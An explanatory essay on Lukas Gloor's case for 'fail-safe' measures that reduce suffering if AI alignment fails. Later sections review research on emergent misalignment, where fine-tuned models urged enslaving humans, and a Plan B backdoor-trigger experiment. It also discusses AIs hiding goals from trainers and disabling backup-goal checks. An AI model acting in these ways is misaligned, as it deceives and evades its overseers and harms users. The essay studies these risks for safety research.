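# Lukas Gloor's case for fail-safe measures in AI safety

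## What the essay argues and the moral view behind it

*Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016), by Lukas Gloor, is an eight-page essay about what to do in case people fail to make advanced artificial intelligence safe. Gloor argues that some failures could involve vastly more suffering than others, so some researchers should work on making a failure less bad while others keep trying to prevent one.

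The essay concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds people at practically every intellectual task. Such a system could outcompete everyone else and shape the future for a very long time, so a great deal depends on alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Gloor uses "classical AI safety" for work that aims at a fully successful, aligned superintelligence, and thinks it looks very difficult. The right group has to build the AI that gains a decisive advantage over its competitors. That group must know how to give an AI good values and have a satisfactory description of those values. It may also need a correct theory of rational decision and protection against many failures that are hard to foresee. A good future might also come about by luck, but Gloor thinks the only safe route is to meet all of these conditions.

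The Foundational Research Institute (FRI), where Gloor worked at the time, published the essay as report FRI-16-1 in June 2016, and he updated it in July. FRI, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, was a research group within effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In the acknowledgements, Gloor credits the central idea to Brian Tomasik, an FRI co-founder known for essays on the suffering of wild animals and the possible suffering of artificial minds.

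Until then, FRI had spent much of its effort on whether AI safety work as a whole reduces suffering on balance. Gloor came to think this question mattered less than it had seemed to, because AI safety covers many kinds of work and a group can choose the kinds that help.

The essay's subtitle was originally "Why 'fail-safe' measures might be our top intervention". It later became "In favor of 'fail-safe' measures", while the abstract stayed the same. The newer subtitle fits the essay better, since Gloor compares these measures with FRI's other options only in passing.

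### Suffering-focused ethics and s-risks

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give priority to preventing suffering. *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) explains that most of these views leave room for other values, and sets out several intuitions behind them. In one thought experiment, a traveller could go to a planet of 1,000 miserable beings and make them happy, or go to an empty planet and fill it with a million happy beings. Many people would go to the miserable beings first, because they care more about making existing beings happy than about creating happy beings.

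In another thought experiment, a person must choose between dying painlessly now and enduring a week of the worst possible torture, followed by forty years of bliss in a virtual world. Anyone who refuses the torture treats extreme suffering as something later happiness cannot make up for. The Center concedes that some people would choose the torture, but argues that accepting it for one's own later reward does not show that one being's happiness can justify another's torture.

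Buddhists and Epicureans offer another reason to focus on reducing suffering. If happiness is the absence of suffering, adding pleasure to an already contented mind achieves little. People may also think that each addition of other good things matters less as they become plentiful, while additional suffering remains just as bad.

These intuitions are hard to turn into a theory. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, acknowledge that philosophers have struggled to formulate an acceptable view on which creating a happy person is morally neutral. Some versions avoid the difficulty by going further and holding that even a very good life is neutral only if it contains no suffering or frustrated wishes, but few people would accept that.

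Gloor writes that, from a suffering-focused standpoint, the main reason to worry about AI is that a powerful and morally indifferent system might turn the resources of whole galaxies partly into suffering, not that it might cause human extinction. Such an outcome is the typical s-risk, or "suffering risk", which Gloor's 2017 paper with Kaj Sotala defines as a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. In the earlier essay, Gloor wrote of "astronomical disvalue" instead.

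The possible scale of suffering depends on how many minds the future could hold. Sotala and Gloor cite estimates of 10<sup>25</sup> minds for a single star and tens of millions of galaxies within eventual reach. If one in a billion of the minds around that one star were in agony, the sufferers would number 10<sup>16</sup>, more than a million times the present human population. An s-risk can therefore occur in a future that is mostly good. In *S-risks*, a talk to effective altruists in Boston, Daniel (2017) gave the example of a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. People who agree that this suffering is bad can still disagree about whether the happiness outweighs it.

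### What Gloor means by "fail-safe"

In engineering, a fail-safe device moves to a safe state when something breaks. The air brakes of a goods train stay off only while there is pressure in the brake pipe. If the pipe bursts, the brakes come on and the train stops.

Gloor uses "fail-safe" in a weaker sense. A footnote to the abstract defines a fail-safe measure as one that, once control of the AI has failed, leads the AI to cause less suffering than it would have caused without the measure. Nobody will observe what would have happened without the measure, and the definition sets no level of suffering that counts as safe. A measure that reduced the number of miserable lives from a trillion to half a trillion would qualify, as would one that did nothing to save humanity but kept the AI from creating minds that suffer. Gloor openly accepts this consequence and has in mind outcomes in which the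 world ends but which could have been much worse.

Elsewhere in the essay, and again with Sotala in 2017, Gloor describes safety nets that make the outcome "as good as it gets under the circumstances". That means achieving the best result still available, which is more demanding than the footnote's standard. The footnote's standard is only that the outcome improves, and this is all the argument needs.

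### The argument step by step

Gloor spreads the reasoning over the abstract, the introduction and the conclusion. Put in order, it comes to five premises:

1. The outcomes in which people fail to align a superintelligence differ enormously in how much suffering they contain.
2. People can foresee, at least roughly, which of these outcomes would be worst, and can influence which one occurs.
3. Steering away from the worst outcomes is easier than achieving full alignment.
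4. Few people are working on it.
5. Nearly all moral views can accept such work.

Gloor concludes that some people should specialise in it.

Gloor argues that AI outcomes could differ greatly, using scenarios that range from an AI with exactly the goals its makers chose, where those goals are cruel or careless, to an AI that nobody controls. He is less sure that people can foresee these differences and influence them. The essay calls it crucial to study how outcomes differ and whether anyone can affect them, and it leaves checking fundamental assumptions to later work. If nobody can tell which design choices lead to the worst failures, it hardly matters that fail-safe work is neglected or that everyone approves of it.

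Gloor's claims about ease and neglect concern what one more researcher could achieve, which is why the conclusion is modest. Gloor assumes that other people are already aiming for the best outcome, and hopes they succeed. If most of them switched to fail-safe work, alignment would become the neglected area instead.

Someone who already gives priority to suffering can reach the conclusion from the first four premises. The claim of broad moral agreement bears on whether people with other values will help, or at least not interfere.

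### How far the moral agreement goes

In the conclusion, Gloor describes fail-safe measures as positive or at worst "unobjectionable" for virtually all value systems. In the abstract, Gloor goes further and describes a broad consensus that avoiding vast amounts of future suffering is an ethical priority. This is a stronger claim because a person can have no objection to a project and still not want to spend anything on it.

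The weaker claim has decent support. Sotala and Gloor reviewed a range of moral theories and found some reason to avoid s-risks in each. People who base morality on rights can object that a mind in agony with no means of escape has lost its autonomy. Those who value flourishing or satisfied preferences can object that such a mind has neither. Prioritarians, who think that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, have a particularly strong reason. But Sotala and Gloor chose not to survey opposing intuitions, so their review shows that many moral views give some reason to avoid s-risks, but not how strong that reason is.

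How much priority s-risks deserve matters when allocating money and talent. Daniel, who then represented FRI, warned against concluding that s-risks deserve top priority just because they are the worst risks. He argued that priority also depends on their probability, the chance of reducing them, and the number of people already trying to do so.

An invented example shows where the views differ. Suppose a superintelligence has a 50% chance of being aligned. Success brings 1,000 units of happiness and no suffering. Failure kills everyone and brings 10 units of suffering and no happiness. A donor can fund either alignment work, which would raise the chance of success by one percentage point, or fail-safe work, which would leave that chance unchanged but halve the suffering that follows a failure.

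| Moral view | Expected gain from alignment work | Expected gain from fail-safe work | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused (here counting only suffering) | 1% × 10 = 0.1 | 50% × 5 = 2.5 | Fail-safe work |
| Classical utilitarian (happiness and suffering count equally) | 1% × (1,000 + 10) = 10.1 | 50% × 5 = 2.5 | Alignment work |
| Concerned mainly with extinction | Extinction one point less likely | None | Alignment work |

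If the team could do fail-safe work without giving up alignment work, none of the three donors in the table would object. The suffering-focused donor would be eager, the utilitarian pleased, and the person worried about extinction indifferent. But the team can do only one job, and two of the three would have it work on alignment. Gloor's conclusion still holds, because suffering-focused people can specialise with their own time and money, but the example doesn't show that the other two donors should fund fail-safe work.

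The utilitarian's ranking depends heavily on the numbers. If the team could raise the chance of alignment by only 0.2 percentage points, alignment work would be worth about 2 units and fail-safe work would rank higher. Fail-safe work would also rank higher if a good future held 100 units of happiness instead of 1,000. Someone can give happiness some weight and still side with Gloor. On the original figures, a person who counts one unit of suffering as heavily as five units of happiness already prefers fail-safe work.

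The institute's later writing allows for this. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2023 *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* says that a classical utilitarian's choice between reducing s-risks and pursuing a flourishing future depends on empirical beliefs. It also concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, which lowers the value of preventing them for anyone who expects the future to go well. Daniel had argued in 2017 that s-risks in general are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. The two claims are compatible because the guide's covers only the worst s-risks, but the guide's is less encouraging for a donor who has to choose.

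Agreement becomes harder still when a measure changes more than the amount of suffering. Sotala and Gloor admit that people with different values will disagree about measures that lower the risk of vast suffering but raise the risk of extinction, or the reverse. They recommend that these people work together on reducing one risk without increasing the other. Daniel's talk gives a toy example of how hard this can be: a superintelligence that shuts down by default after 1,000 years. The timer would end long-lasting suffering and do little against extinction. But if an AI with this timer turned out to be aligned, the shutdown could prevent most of the good future the AI was meant to secure, and a classical utilitarian would object strongly. Measures can fairly be called "unobjectionable" only if they stay inactive when alignment succeeds and do not make success less likely.

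Many people are unsure which moral view is right, and the Center on Long-Term Risk considers this a reason to favour work that almost every view endorses to some degree. The philosopher William MacAskill argues from the same uncertainty for keeping humanity alive, so that later generations can think further and choose better. The Center replies that people also lose control of the future in many s-risk scenarios, so preventing them keeps choices open too. This reply works better for preventing s-risks in general than for fail-safe measures, because Gloor defines those as measures that make a difference after control has failed, and by then people may have no choices left to protect. Somebody who cares most about keeping options open would still put alignment first.

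## How outcomes could differ in suffering when alignment fails

Gloor's first premise is that alignment failures can differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. Gloor supports this with scenarios sorted by how much control the builders had. In some, the builders get exactly the AI they wanted but wanted the wrong thing. In others, they narrowly miss a good goal or lose control altogether.

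### Controlled AI with bad goals

A controlled AI does what its makers intended, so alignment has technically succeeded. If its makers cared only about humans, it would ignore the suffering of animals in its simulations or of the programs that do its work. Its makers may also have wanted revenge, like religious fundamentalists who build an AI to punish sinners. Or they may have given every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. Some owners would enjoy seeing others hurt. If one in a thousand of eight billion owners used a planet for cruelty, there would be eight million such planets.

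Gloor's remaining example is an AI that follows classical utilitarianism and makes no concessions to other moral views. It would prefer to avoid suffering, but it would also want to colonise space quickly. Sotala and Gloor cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay loses 10<sup>14</sup> potential lives. At that rate, spending a day redesigning worker robots so that they cannot suffer would lose more than 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> potential lives, so the AI might well use robots that suffer. Gloor thinks a more cooperative AI could avoid most of this suffering with little sacrifice, perhaps by giving up no more than 15% of the happy simulations it would otherwise run.

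The remedy in all these cases is to give the builders better values or more reason to cooperate. Gloor therefore doesn't count work on controlled AI as fail-safe work.

### Uncontrolled AI and instrumental suffering

An uncontrolled AI would probably not aim to cause suffering. Gloor thinks its goals are unlikely to concern sentient beings (beings that can feel) unless its design imitates a brain. The usual example is the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Any suffering it caused would be instrumental, a by-product of the factories, research and spacecraft it needed to make paperclips.

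One source of such suffering would be the AI's workers, the huge numbers of programs it would need to run robots and do science. Some of them might be able to suffer. Sotala and Gloor point out that pain guides behaviour in animals, and that evolution's use of it suggests it may be the simplest way to do so. They add that the workers might have bad feelings without good ones. On one psychological theory, fear and disgust trigger specific responses, while joy encourages play, through which an individual builds skills and friendships. An AI that kept tight control of its workers might benefit from the specific responses but have little use for play.

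The AI might also simulate the evolution of life on many planets, for example to estimate how common aliens are and what they want. If the simulations were detailed enough, the animals in them would suffer as wild animals do. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik doubts that the simulations could be exact, because simulating a planet precisely seems to require a computer larger than the planet. The AI would have to simplify, and nobody knows how much detail a simulated animal needs before it can feel anything.

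Finally, an expanding AI might meet another and fight it over resources. Sotala and Gloor add the possibility of extortion, in which an AI creates suffering minds, or threatens to, because its opponent cares about them.

### Whether digital minds can suffer

Most of these scenarios assume that programs can suffer. Gloor's evidence for this is that evolution has produced many sentient minds, which he takes as a weak sign that some of the easiest ways to build a mind also make it capable of suffering. He concedes that it is unclear whether worker programs would work best if they sometimes suffered.

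Philosophers disagree about whether a program could be conscious. McClelland's *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) explains that biological naturalists regard consciousness as a biological phenomenon and doubt that computers could have it, while computational functionalists think it does not depend on what a system is made of. Consciousness also may not be enough for suffering. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's view that a conscious system suffers only if it also has a model of itself, has states that feel bad, and cannot recognise its self-model as a model. On this view, anyone who could reliably leave out one of these features would prevent the suffering. An indifferent AI would have no reason to try, but it would create fewer suffering programs by accident than if consciousness alone were enough.

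Evidence from existing AI systems doesn't settle whether such systems can suffer. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, combined 13 views of consciousness with expert judgements on 206 indicators. They found that the evidence counts against consciousness in the language models of 2024, though not decisively, and strongly favours it in chickens. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reviewed three studies that report states resembling pleasure and pain in language models. In one, researchers showed models two conversations and asked which had made them happier. Williams argues that such tests cannot distinguish a pleasant state from a preference, a value judgement or role-play.

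Someone who gives programs a one-in-ten chance of being able to suffer should cut the expected digital suffering in every scenario by 90%. This doesn't change the order of the scenarios if the chance is the same for all digital minds, but it may well differ. A detailed copy of a person is more likely to meet Metzinger's requirements than a program that steers a factory robot, so doubts about simple programs reduce the expected suffering under a paperclip maximiser more than in a future full of simulated people.

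### The opportunity-cost argument

If the suffering comes from what an AI builds while pursuing its goal, an AI with a modest goal could be worse than one with a boundless goal. Gloor thanks Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, for this idea.

A paperclip maximiser can always turn more resources into paperclips, so it will stop doing research or planning once that would add fewer paperclips than the same resources could make directly. Gloor contrasts it with a "paperclip protector", whose only goal is to keep a single paperclip safe. Once the paperclip is secure, the protector can use the rest of a galaxy to simulate possible alien attackers without giving up anything it values, however little the simulations add to the paperclip's safety. An AI that cares only about its own reward signal has much the same incentives.

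Suppose each AI controls 100 units of resources (the numbers here are invented). The maximiser uses 5 units for instrumental computation, and the protector uses all 100. If 1% of this computation involves suffering, that is 0.05 units for the maximiser and 1 unit for the protector, twenty times as much.

The low figure for the maximiser is plausible. Tomasik expects that its factories, once built, would mostly run on fixed routines with a few intelligent supervisors, so there would be little cause for distress. He makes an exception for AIs whose goals themselves require complex computation.

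The protector's 100 units are more doubtful, because an AI that is easy to satisfy might not expand at all. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives a reason to think it would. An AI that wants just ten paperclips can always make a little more certain that there are ten, and it would rather do this than stop. Tomasik likewise expects an advanced reward-seeking AI to colonise space, if only to guard against invaders. But he thinks designers could build an AI that accepts a good-enough result and tries simple plans first, and such an AI might kill everyone and then stay on Earth. In the example, a protector that stopped at 5 units would cause no more suffering than the maximiser.

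Gloor raises a different problem in a footnote. Protectors may be easier to compromise with, and may agree to help a maximiser in exchange for something they want. If the protector gave 95 of its 100 units to paperclip production in return for a guarantee that its own paperclip would be safe, the two totals would again be equal.

The example also assumes that suffering makes up the same share of both AIs' computation. Much of the protector's extra work might be simple checks on its paperclip that involve no minds. If the protector's share were below 0.05%, it would cause less suffering than the maximiser. Gloor concludes only that uncontrolled AI "should be steered away" from protector types. This is reasonable advice if such an AI would expand and keep running complex simulations.

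### Why a near miss might be worse than plain failure

In a near miss, the builders know the risks and try to give the AI good goals, but make a mistake. Gloor imagines an AI whose goal describes human-like beings and conditions meant to be good for them. Because of a programming error or a loophole, those conditions are actually bad, and the AI fills as much of the universe as it can with miserable creatures. An AI could also care about the right beings in the right way and still act disastrously because of a flaw in how it forms beliefs or makes decisions.

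The mistake could come from people's own values. Sotala and Gloor mention opponents of anaesthesia in Victorian London, who thought preventing "improper" dreams during labour mattered more than relieving women's pain. An AI that learned its values from human history might give such ideas far too much weight.

On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes two toy cases. In "SignFlip", an AI has a perfect description of human values, but an error puts a minus sign in front of it, so the AI brings about whatever people hate most. In "MisconfiguredMinds", people ask for as many happy creatures as possible, but the AI slightly misunderstands happiness and creates minds with severe mental illness. Tomasik thinks the second case is a little more realistic. He also thinks it would involve far less suffering for the same resources, because the AI is not aiming at suffering.

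He also gives an example from 2016, when an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's technical staff about a suspicious email. The reply called the email "legitimate" when its writer had meant "illegitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account. Neither a correct answer nor gibberish would have done any harm.

A paperclip maximiser creates minds only when it needs them, whereas a near-miss AI may create them as its main purpose. That is why Gloor thinks near misses may be worse. If they are, some alignment work could increase expected suffering, as these invented numbers show:

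| | Success | Near miss | Uncontrolled AI | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering in each outcome | 1 | 100 | 10 | |
| Original odds | 20% | 10% | 70% | 17.2 |
| Odds after more alignment work | 25% | 15% | 60% | 21.25 |
| Original odds, near-miss suffering halved to 50 | 20% | 10% | 70% | 12.2 |

Alignment work makes success more likely here but raises expected suffering from 17.2 to 21.25. Making near misses half as bad lowers it to 12.2.

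This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that a near miss is ten times as bad as uncontrolled AI. If it were less than 1.9 times as bad, the same alignment work would reduce expected suffering. The second is that when alignment work makes uncontrolled AI ten percentage points less likely, half of that probability shifts to near misses. With the suffering figures in the table, alignment work reduces expected suffering only if it raises the probability of success by more than ten points for every point it adds to the probability of a near miss.

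Later alignment work might do much better than that. Tomasik compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve, on which tax revenue rises and then falls as the tax rate goes up. A near miss is almost impossible without alignment research, because nobody tries to give the AI human values, and perfect research would prevent one, so the risk peaks somewhere in between. Past the peak, further work might change the odds in the table to 30% success, 5% near miss and 65% uncontrolled AI, for an expected total of 11.8. That is slightly better than halving the harm of near misses. Nobody knows which side of the peak the field is on now.

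Tomasik isn't sure that near misses are worse overall. An AI that has learned most of human values might at least avoid causing the worst agonies, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate torture if that were useful. Many near-miss AIs might also misunderstand sentience and create much less of it than an aligned AI would. His main reason for treating near misses as especially dangerous is SignFlip and similar errors, which could be devastating enough to matter even at a very low probability.

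### Separation from hyperexistential risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence, proposed a design principle to guard against errors of this kind. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), he defines a hyperexistential risk as the risk of an AI causing an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He proposes that builders should keep their designs far from any design that poses such a risk.

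Suppose an AI contains a complete description of human values, V, and tries to maximise V. A single flipped sign would make it maximise −V and so aim for the worst possible future by human standards. An extortionist could also exploit V, because the most effective threat against this AI is to bring about whatever V ranks lowest.

Yudkowsky considers a patch in which the builders add a term W, so that the AI maximises V + W. Under W, the worst possible event is something harmless, such as the creation of a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code written on it. If the sign then flipped, the AI would fill the universe with such pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. But Yudkowsky thinks the patch would fail. The AI would notice that the event is only likely to happen because W penalises it, and would leave W out when it designed its successor. A better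 version of W would penalise something that would happen now and then anyway, with so little weight that the AI made only a small effort to prevent it.

Gloor would rather not give an early AI a complete description of human values. Such an AI should do limited tasks and avoid side effects its operators have not approved. If it learns from examples, the people who label them should mark death and fates worse than death with the same label, "bad". The AI then lacks the information to work out which futures are worse than death, so flipping the sign of its goal cannot lead it to them. An early AI should therefore not try to learn human values in general, though some alignment researchers want it to.

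The drawback of this advice is that an AI without a full description of human values cannot build the best future by itself. Yudkowsky accepts this for a first AI. He argues that an AI powerful enough to save the world is always close to one that could destroy it, so builders cannot stay far from ordinary catastrophe. But they can stay well clear of outcomes worse than extinction, because those are a much smaller target.

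Sotala and Gloor list Yudkowsky's principle among possible safeguards against s-risks. It would not help with instrumental suffering, because Yudkowsky compares outcomes with a universe full of paperclips, and Gloor thinks making those paperclips could itself involve astronomical suffering.

### Emergent misalignment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) shows how a small change in training can affect a model's behavior outside the trained task. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o additional training on 6,000 programming tasks. Each answer contained code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

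After researchers retrained GPT-4o on code with security flaws, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. In some answers it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. With the newer GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%, while weaker models showed almost no effect. The researchers call this "emergent misalignment". It didn't appear in models trained on secure code, or on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. They suspect that the model learns the apparent bad intent behind the code as well as the flaws.

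In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), other researchers found the same pattern after training models on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice produced it slightly more often than obviously wrong advice. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that some models trained on a mixture of flawed code and other data behaved well in standard tests but gave misaligned answers when the instructions mentioned coding.

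These results make one part of the near-miss argument more believable. A small fault in training may turn a model against people on many subjects at once, rather than just making it slightly worse than intended. Careful developers could also miss the fault.

Emergent misalignment otherwise differs from Gloor's scenario. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, whereas a near-miss AI pursues its flawed goal across the universe. They warn that their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice, and they did not study suffering. They also ran the experiment on a model without alignment training, and it gave misaligned answers more often than the version with it. If emergent misalignment were a small-scale near miss, the near-miss argument would imply that the version with alignment training should give more misaligned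 answers.

### Whether anyone can rank the outcomes

Gloor's essay doesn't settle which failures are worst. He recommends work on near misses because they may be worse than uncontrolled AI, but part of his case for working on the most likely AI designs assumes that uncontrolled AI is worse.

In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik makes a similar comparison using made-up amounts of suffering for a typical "rogue" AI and for one inspired by human values. For example, he assigns the rogue AI 80 units for painful experiments and simulations, and the human-inspired AI 60 because people have some empathy. He also assigns the human-inspired AI 100 units for simulations that people would value for their own sake but that might contain horrors. The totals are 210 units for the rogue AI and about 228 for the human-inspired one.

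The gap of 18 units means little, because Tomasik subtracts 50 units from the human-inspired total just for ways of reducing suffering that nobody can yet imagine, and he says the whole analysis has "huge error bars". The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* similarly says that uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive, how fast it will improve and how it will work makes it hard to tell which safety measures are promising.

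Narrower comparisons, between two designs that differ in one respect, can be enough for fail-safe work. Tomasik gives the example of an AI whose goal is to minimise something, such as cancer, and one whose goal is to maximise something. If physics allowed an AI to change the size of the universe, the minimiser would try to shrink it and the suffering in it, while the maximiser would try to expand it, which would increase the suffering. He is confident that the minimiser would be vastly preferable if control failed, though he can't say whether a rogue AI is worse than a human-inspired one.

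## The proposed measures and whether they can work

Gloor proposes several ways to avoid the worst outcomes. Some, which he doesn't call fail-safe, aim to give a controlled AI better values. They include persuading people to care about animals and unusual minds, promoting cooperation between people with different values, and funding the AI safety project with the best values.

Gloor classes targeted safety work and "graceful fails" as fail-safe measures. Targeted safety work is ordinary safety research aimed at the failures that would cause the most suffering. A graceful fail is a change made in advance so that a failure does less harm. Only graceful fails clearly fit the essay's definition, which concerns what happens after control has failed. Targeted safety work, such as a better off-switch for a dangerous kind of AI, mainly makes failure less likely, as classical AI safety does.

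### Choosing which safety problems to solve first

Gloor wants researchers to solve the problems behind the worst near misses first, so that later progress is unlikely to end in one. By this reasoning, protection against a flipped sign should come before a fuller description of human values. Gloor asks whether writing down an AI's goal explicitly is more likely to go badly wrong than describing a procedure for working out what people would want. He also asks whether corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, would reduce the risk of vast suffering.

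This plan requires researchers to know which mistakes are worst before anyone has made them, and to have some control over the order of discoveries. A team that finds a better way to teach an AI human values can't easily stop others from using it until the safeguards are ready.

Gloor also suggests applying safety work to the kind of AI whose failure would be worst. One candidate is the reinforcement learner, which learns by trial and error to get as much reward as possible. A very capable one might seize control of its own reward signal, first taking over the world to keep that signal safe. It would then resemble the paperclip protector. Gloor suggests research on how to interrupt such learners safely and teach them values. Developers use reinforcement learning on today's language models, but only after training them to predict huge amounts of text, and it is unclear whether the resulting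 models pursue reward itself.

The other candidate is an AI developed after whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software. If emulation came first, neuroscience would be so advanced that engineers would probably model later AIs on the brain. Those AIs would be more likely to have human-like values, including cruel ones or ones slightly different from those intended. Gloor considered this work less urgent because he thought this path would take longer, and the progress of language models since then has made it less urgent still.

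An AI design whose values are very hard to control is of little use for classical AI safety. Gloor argues that fail-safe work needs only enough control to prevent the worst outcomes, so it can focus on whichever design is most likely to produce superintelligence, provided that uncontrolled AI is worse than nearly controlled AI.

He adds that none of this work should speed up AI development, either in general or for the hard-to-control designs under study. This condition is hard to meet because a method that makes an AI easier to control usually makes it more useful too. For instance, safety researchers took an early interest in training on human ratings, which later helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

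### Backup goals and dummy goals

Gloor's main example of a graceful fail is a backup goal. If the AI's main goal failed certain safety checks, a simpler and less ambitious goal would take over.

The difficulty is deciding when the backup should take over. If the check comes too late, the AI may already be powerful enough to disable it, and would have reason to, because the backup would end the AI's pursuit of its main goal. A check that comes too early or raises a false alarm may replace a good goal and lose a good future. Gloor notes that people with different values would have to agree on the criteria.

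The proposed measures might not work, as an example with invented numbers shows. Of 100 possible AIs, 50 are aligned and would each create 1,000 units of happiness. The other 50 are misaligned and would each create 10 units of suffering, or 5 if they pursued the backup goal. A check that catches 45 of the misaligned AIs prevents 225 units of suffering, but a single false alarm among the aligned AIs loses 1,000 units of happiness. A classical utilitarian would therefore reject a check with even one false alarm, while someone who counts only suffering would welcome it.

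A modest backup goal is also risky, because an AI whose goal is easy to satisfy may become a paperclip protector, which by Gloor's opportunity-cost argument could be worse than a maximiser. The backup would therefore have to stop the AI from expanding as well as give it a simple goal.

Gloor proposes "dummy goals" for researchers who take no special safety precautions. These researchers would test early systems on a goal that is easy to program and provides interesting problems for measuring progress. If a system unexpectedly jumped to superintelligence, this goal would lead to a decent outcome. Researchers who think such a jump very unlikely would have to do little to follow the proposal. But Gloor doesn't name a goal that meets these conditions, and he concedes that it is hard to get projects that take no special precautions to care.

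Both proposals assume that engineers write an AI's goal as a separate piece of code, which they can check or replace. Today's language models have no such component. Developers train them on examples and feedback, and any goals they acquire are encoded somewhere in billions of learned numbers. Developers can't simply switch such a model to a backup goal, but they can try to train it to fail less severely. Targeted safety work applies more easily to these models, since it doesn't depend on hand-written goals.

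### Whether avoiding the worst is easier

Gloor's four conditions for a utopia are the right builders, a way to give an AI good values, a satisfactory description of those values, and protection against unforeseen failures, including mistakes in decision theory. If each condition had a 70% chance of being met, independently of the others, the chance of meeting all four would be only about 24% (0.7<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.24). The conditions probably aren't independent, because a team able to meet one is more likely to meet the rest. If they all held or failed together, the chance of meeting all four would be 70%.

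Even the low figure wouldn't show that a fail-safe is feasible, because a fail-safe also depends on four conditions. Researchers must identify an especially bad outcome, find a way to prevent it and persuade the AI's builders to use it. The measure must then still work despite whatever went wrong with the rest of the AI. If each condition has a 70% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four is also 24%. The last may be the hardest to meet, since the error that ruined the main goal could also ruin the fail-safe.

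Gloor's case rests on the idea that avoiding some outcomes is easier than reaching a single specific one. This is true for people who have some control over what happens. A driver can stay away from a cliff more easily than reach a particular parking space, but a driver whose steering has failed can do neither. Gloor states in the introduction that avoidance is easier, but writes in the conclusion only that fail-safe measures "might end up being more tractable", and this weaker claim is better supported.

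### Why not align the AI fully?

In *Plan B*, a February 2025 talk, Julian Stastny, who worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, gave four reasons why people might be able to partly influence an AI even where they can't fully align it. For example, Stastny hoped to make misaligned AIs less spiteful. These reasons address the objection that if people can still shape a misaligned AI, they should use that influence to align it.

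His first reason is that many different hidden goals would lead an AI to behave well in training so that it can pursue them later. Training may therefore leave the exact goal open, and developers might be able to influence whether the AI wants only paperclips or also wants to harm others. Second, the AI probably uses some of the same internal machinery for its good behaviour and its hidden aims, so training one could change the other. Third, some goals are compatible. For example, an AI that wants paperclips and a person who wants red things can both be content with red paperclips. Finally, lying about one's goals is risky when researchers are looking for lies, so an AI might hide only some of its goals and leave the others open to training.

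Stastny called these considerations "super theoretical". The first consideration also counts against his position, because if training can easily improve a goal, later training may just as easily make it worse.

An early experiment gave some support to the idea of shared machinery. Researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models to answer "MEOW MEOW MEOW" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then trained the models to answer in lowercase on prompts without the trigger. When the researchers brought the trigger back, some models no longer gave the trained phrase. Others still did, but now often in lowercase, including one that had never produced it in lowercase before the second round of training.

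### The Plan B experiment

Stastny and his colleagues ran the main experiment on three open models: Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral Small (about 22 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (32 billion). In the first stage, they trained each model to help with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger, and to refuse them otherwise. The trigger represented the circumstances in which a misaligned AI would show its true behaviour.

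The second stage was safety training without the trigger. The researchers trained the models to rank possible answers to a harmful request in this order:

1. a refusal
2. a useless or misleading answer
3. a useful answer

They also trained the models to keep helping with harmless requests. Each stage used about 3,000 to 5,000 examples.

The researchers then restored the trigger and had another language model score the answers. After the first stage, the answers to harmful requests had scored around 7.5 out of 10 for usefulness. Ordinary safety training, which only taught the models to prefer refusals to useful answers, barely changed that score. The Plan B ranking sharply reduced the number of highly harmful answers, though some remained. It also helped against several kinds of prompt designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

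Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, suggested a further comparison to check whether any unusual training would have had this effect. It replaced the useless answer with a refusal in German. This worked well at first, apparently because a stock refusal in German was so unexpected that training on it destroyed the trigger behaviour. Once the researchers used more natural refusals, Plan B did better. The comparison methods mostly made the models refuse more often, while Plan B mostly made their answers less useful.

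Plan B had little effect on the models' scores on two standard tests of general ability, but it made them somewhat less likely to refuse requests. The extra answers were almost never useful to someone with harmful aims, but Stastny still wanted thorough testing before any company used the method. The researchers didn't compare it with standard techniques for removing hidden triggers. Stastny described the paper as "soon-to-be published" and had no follow-up work planned.

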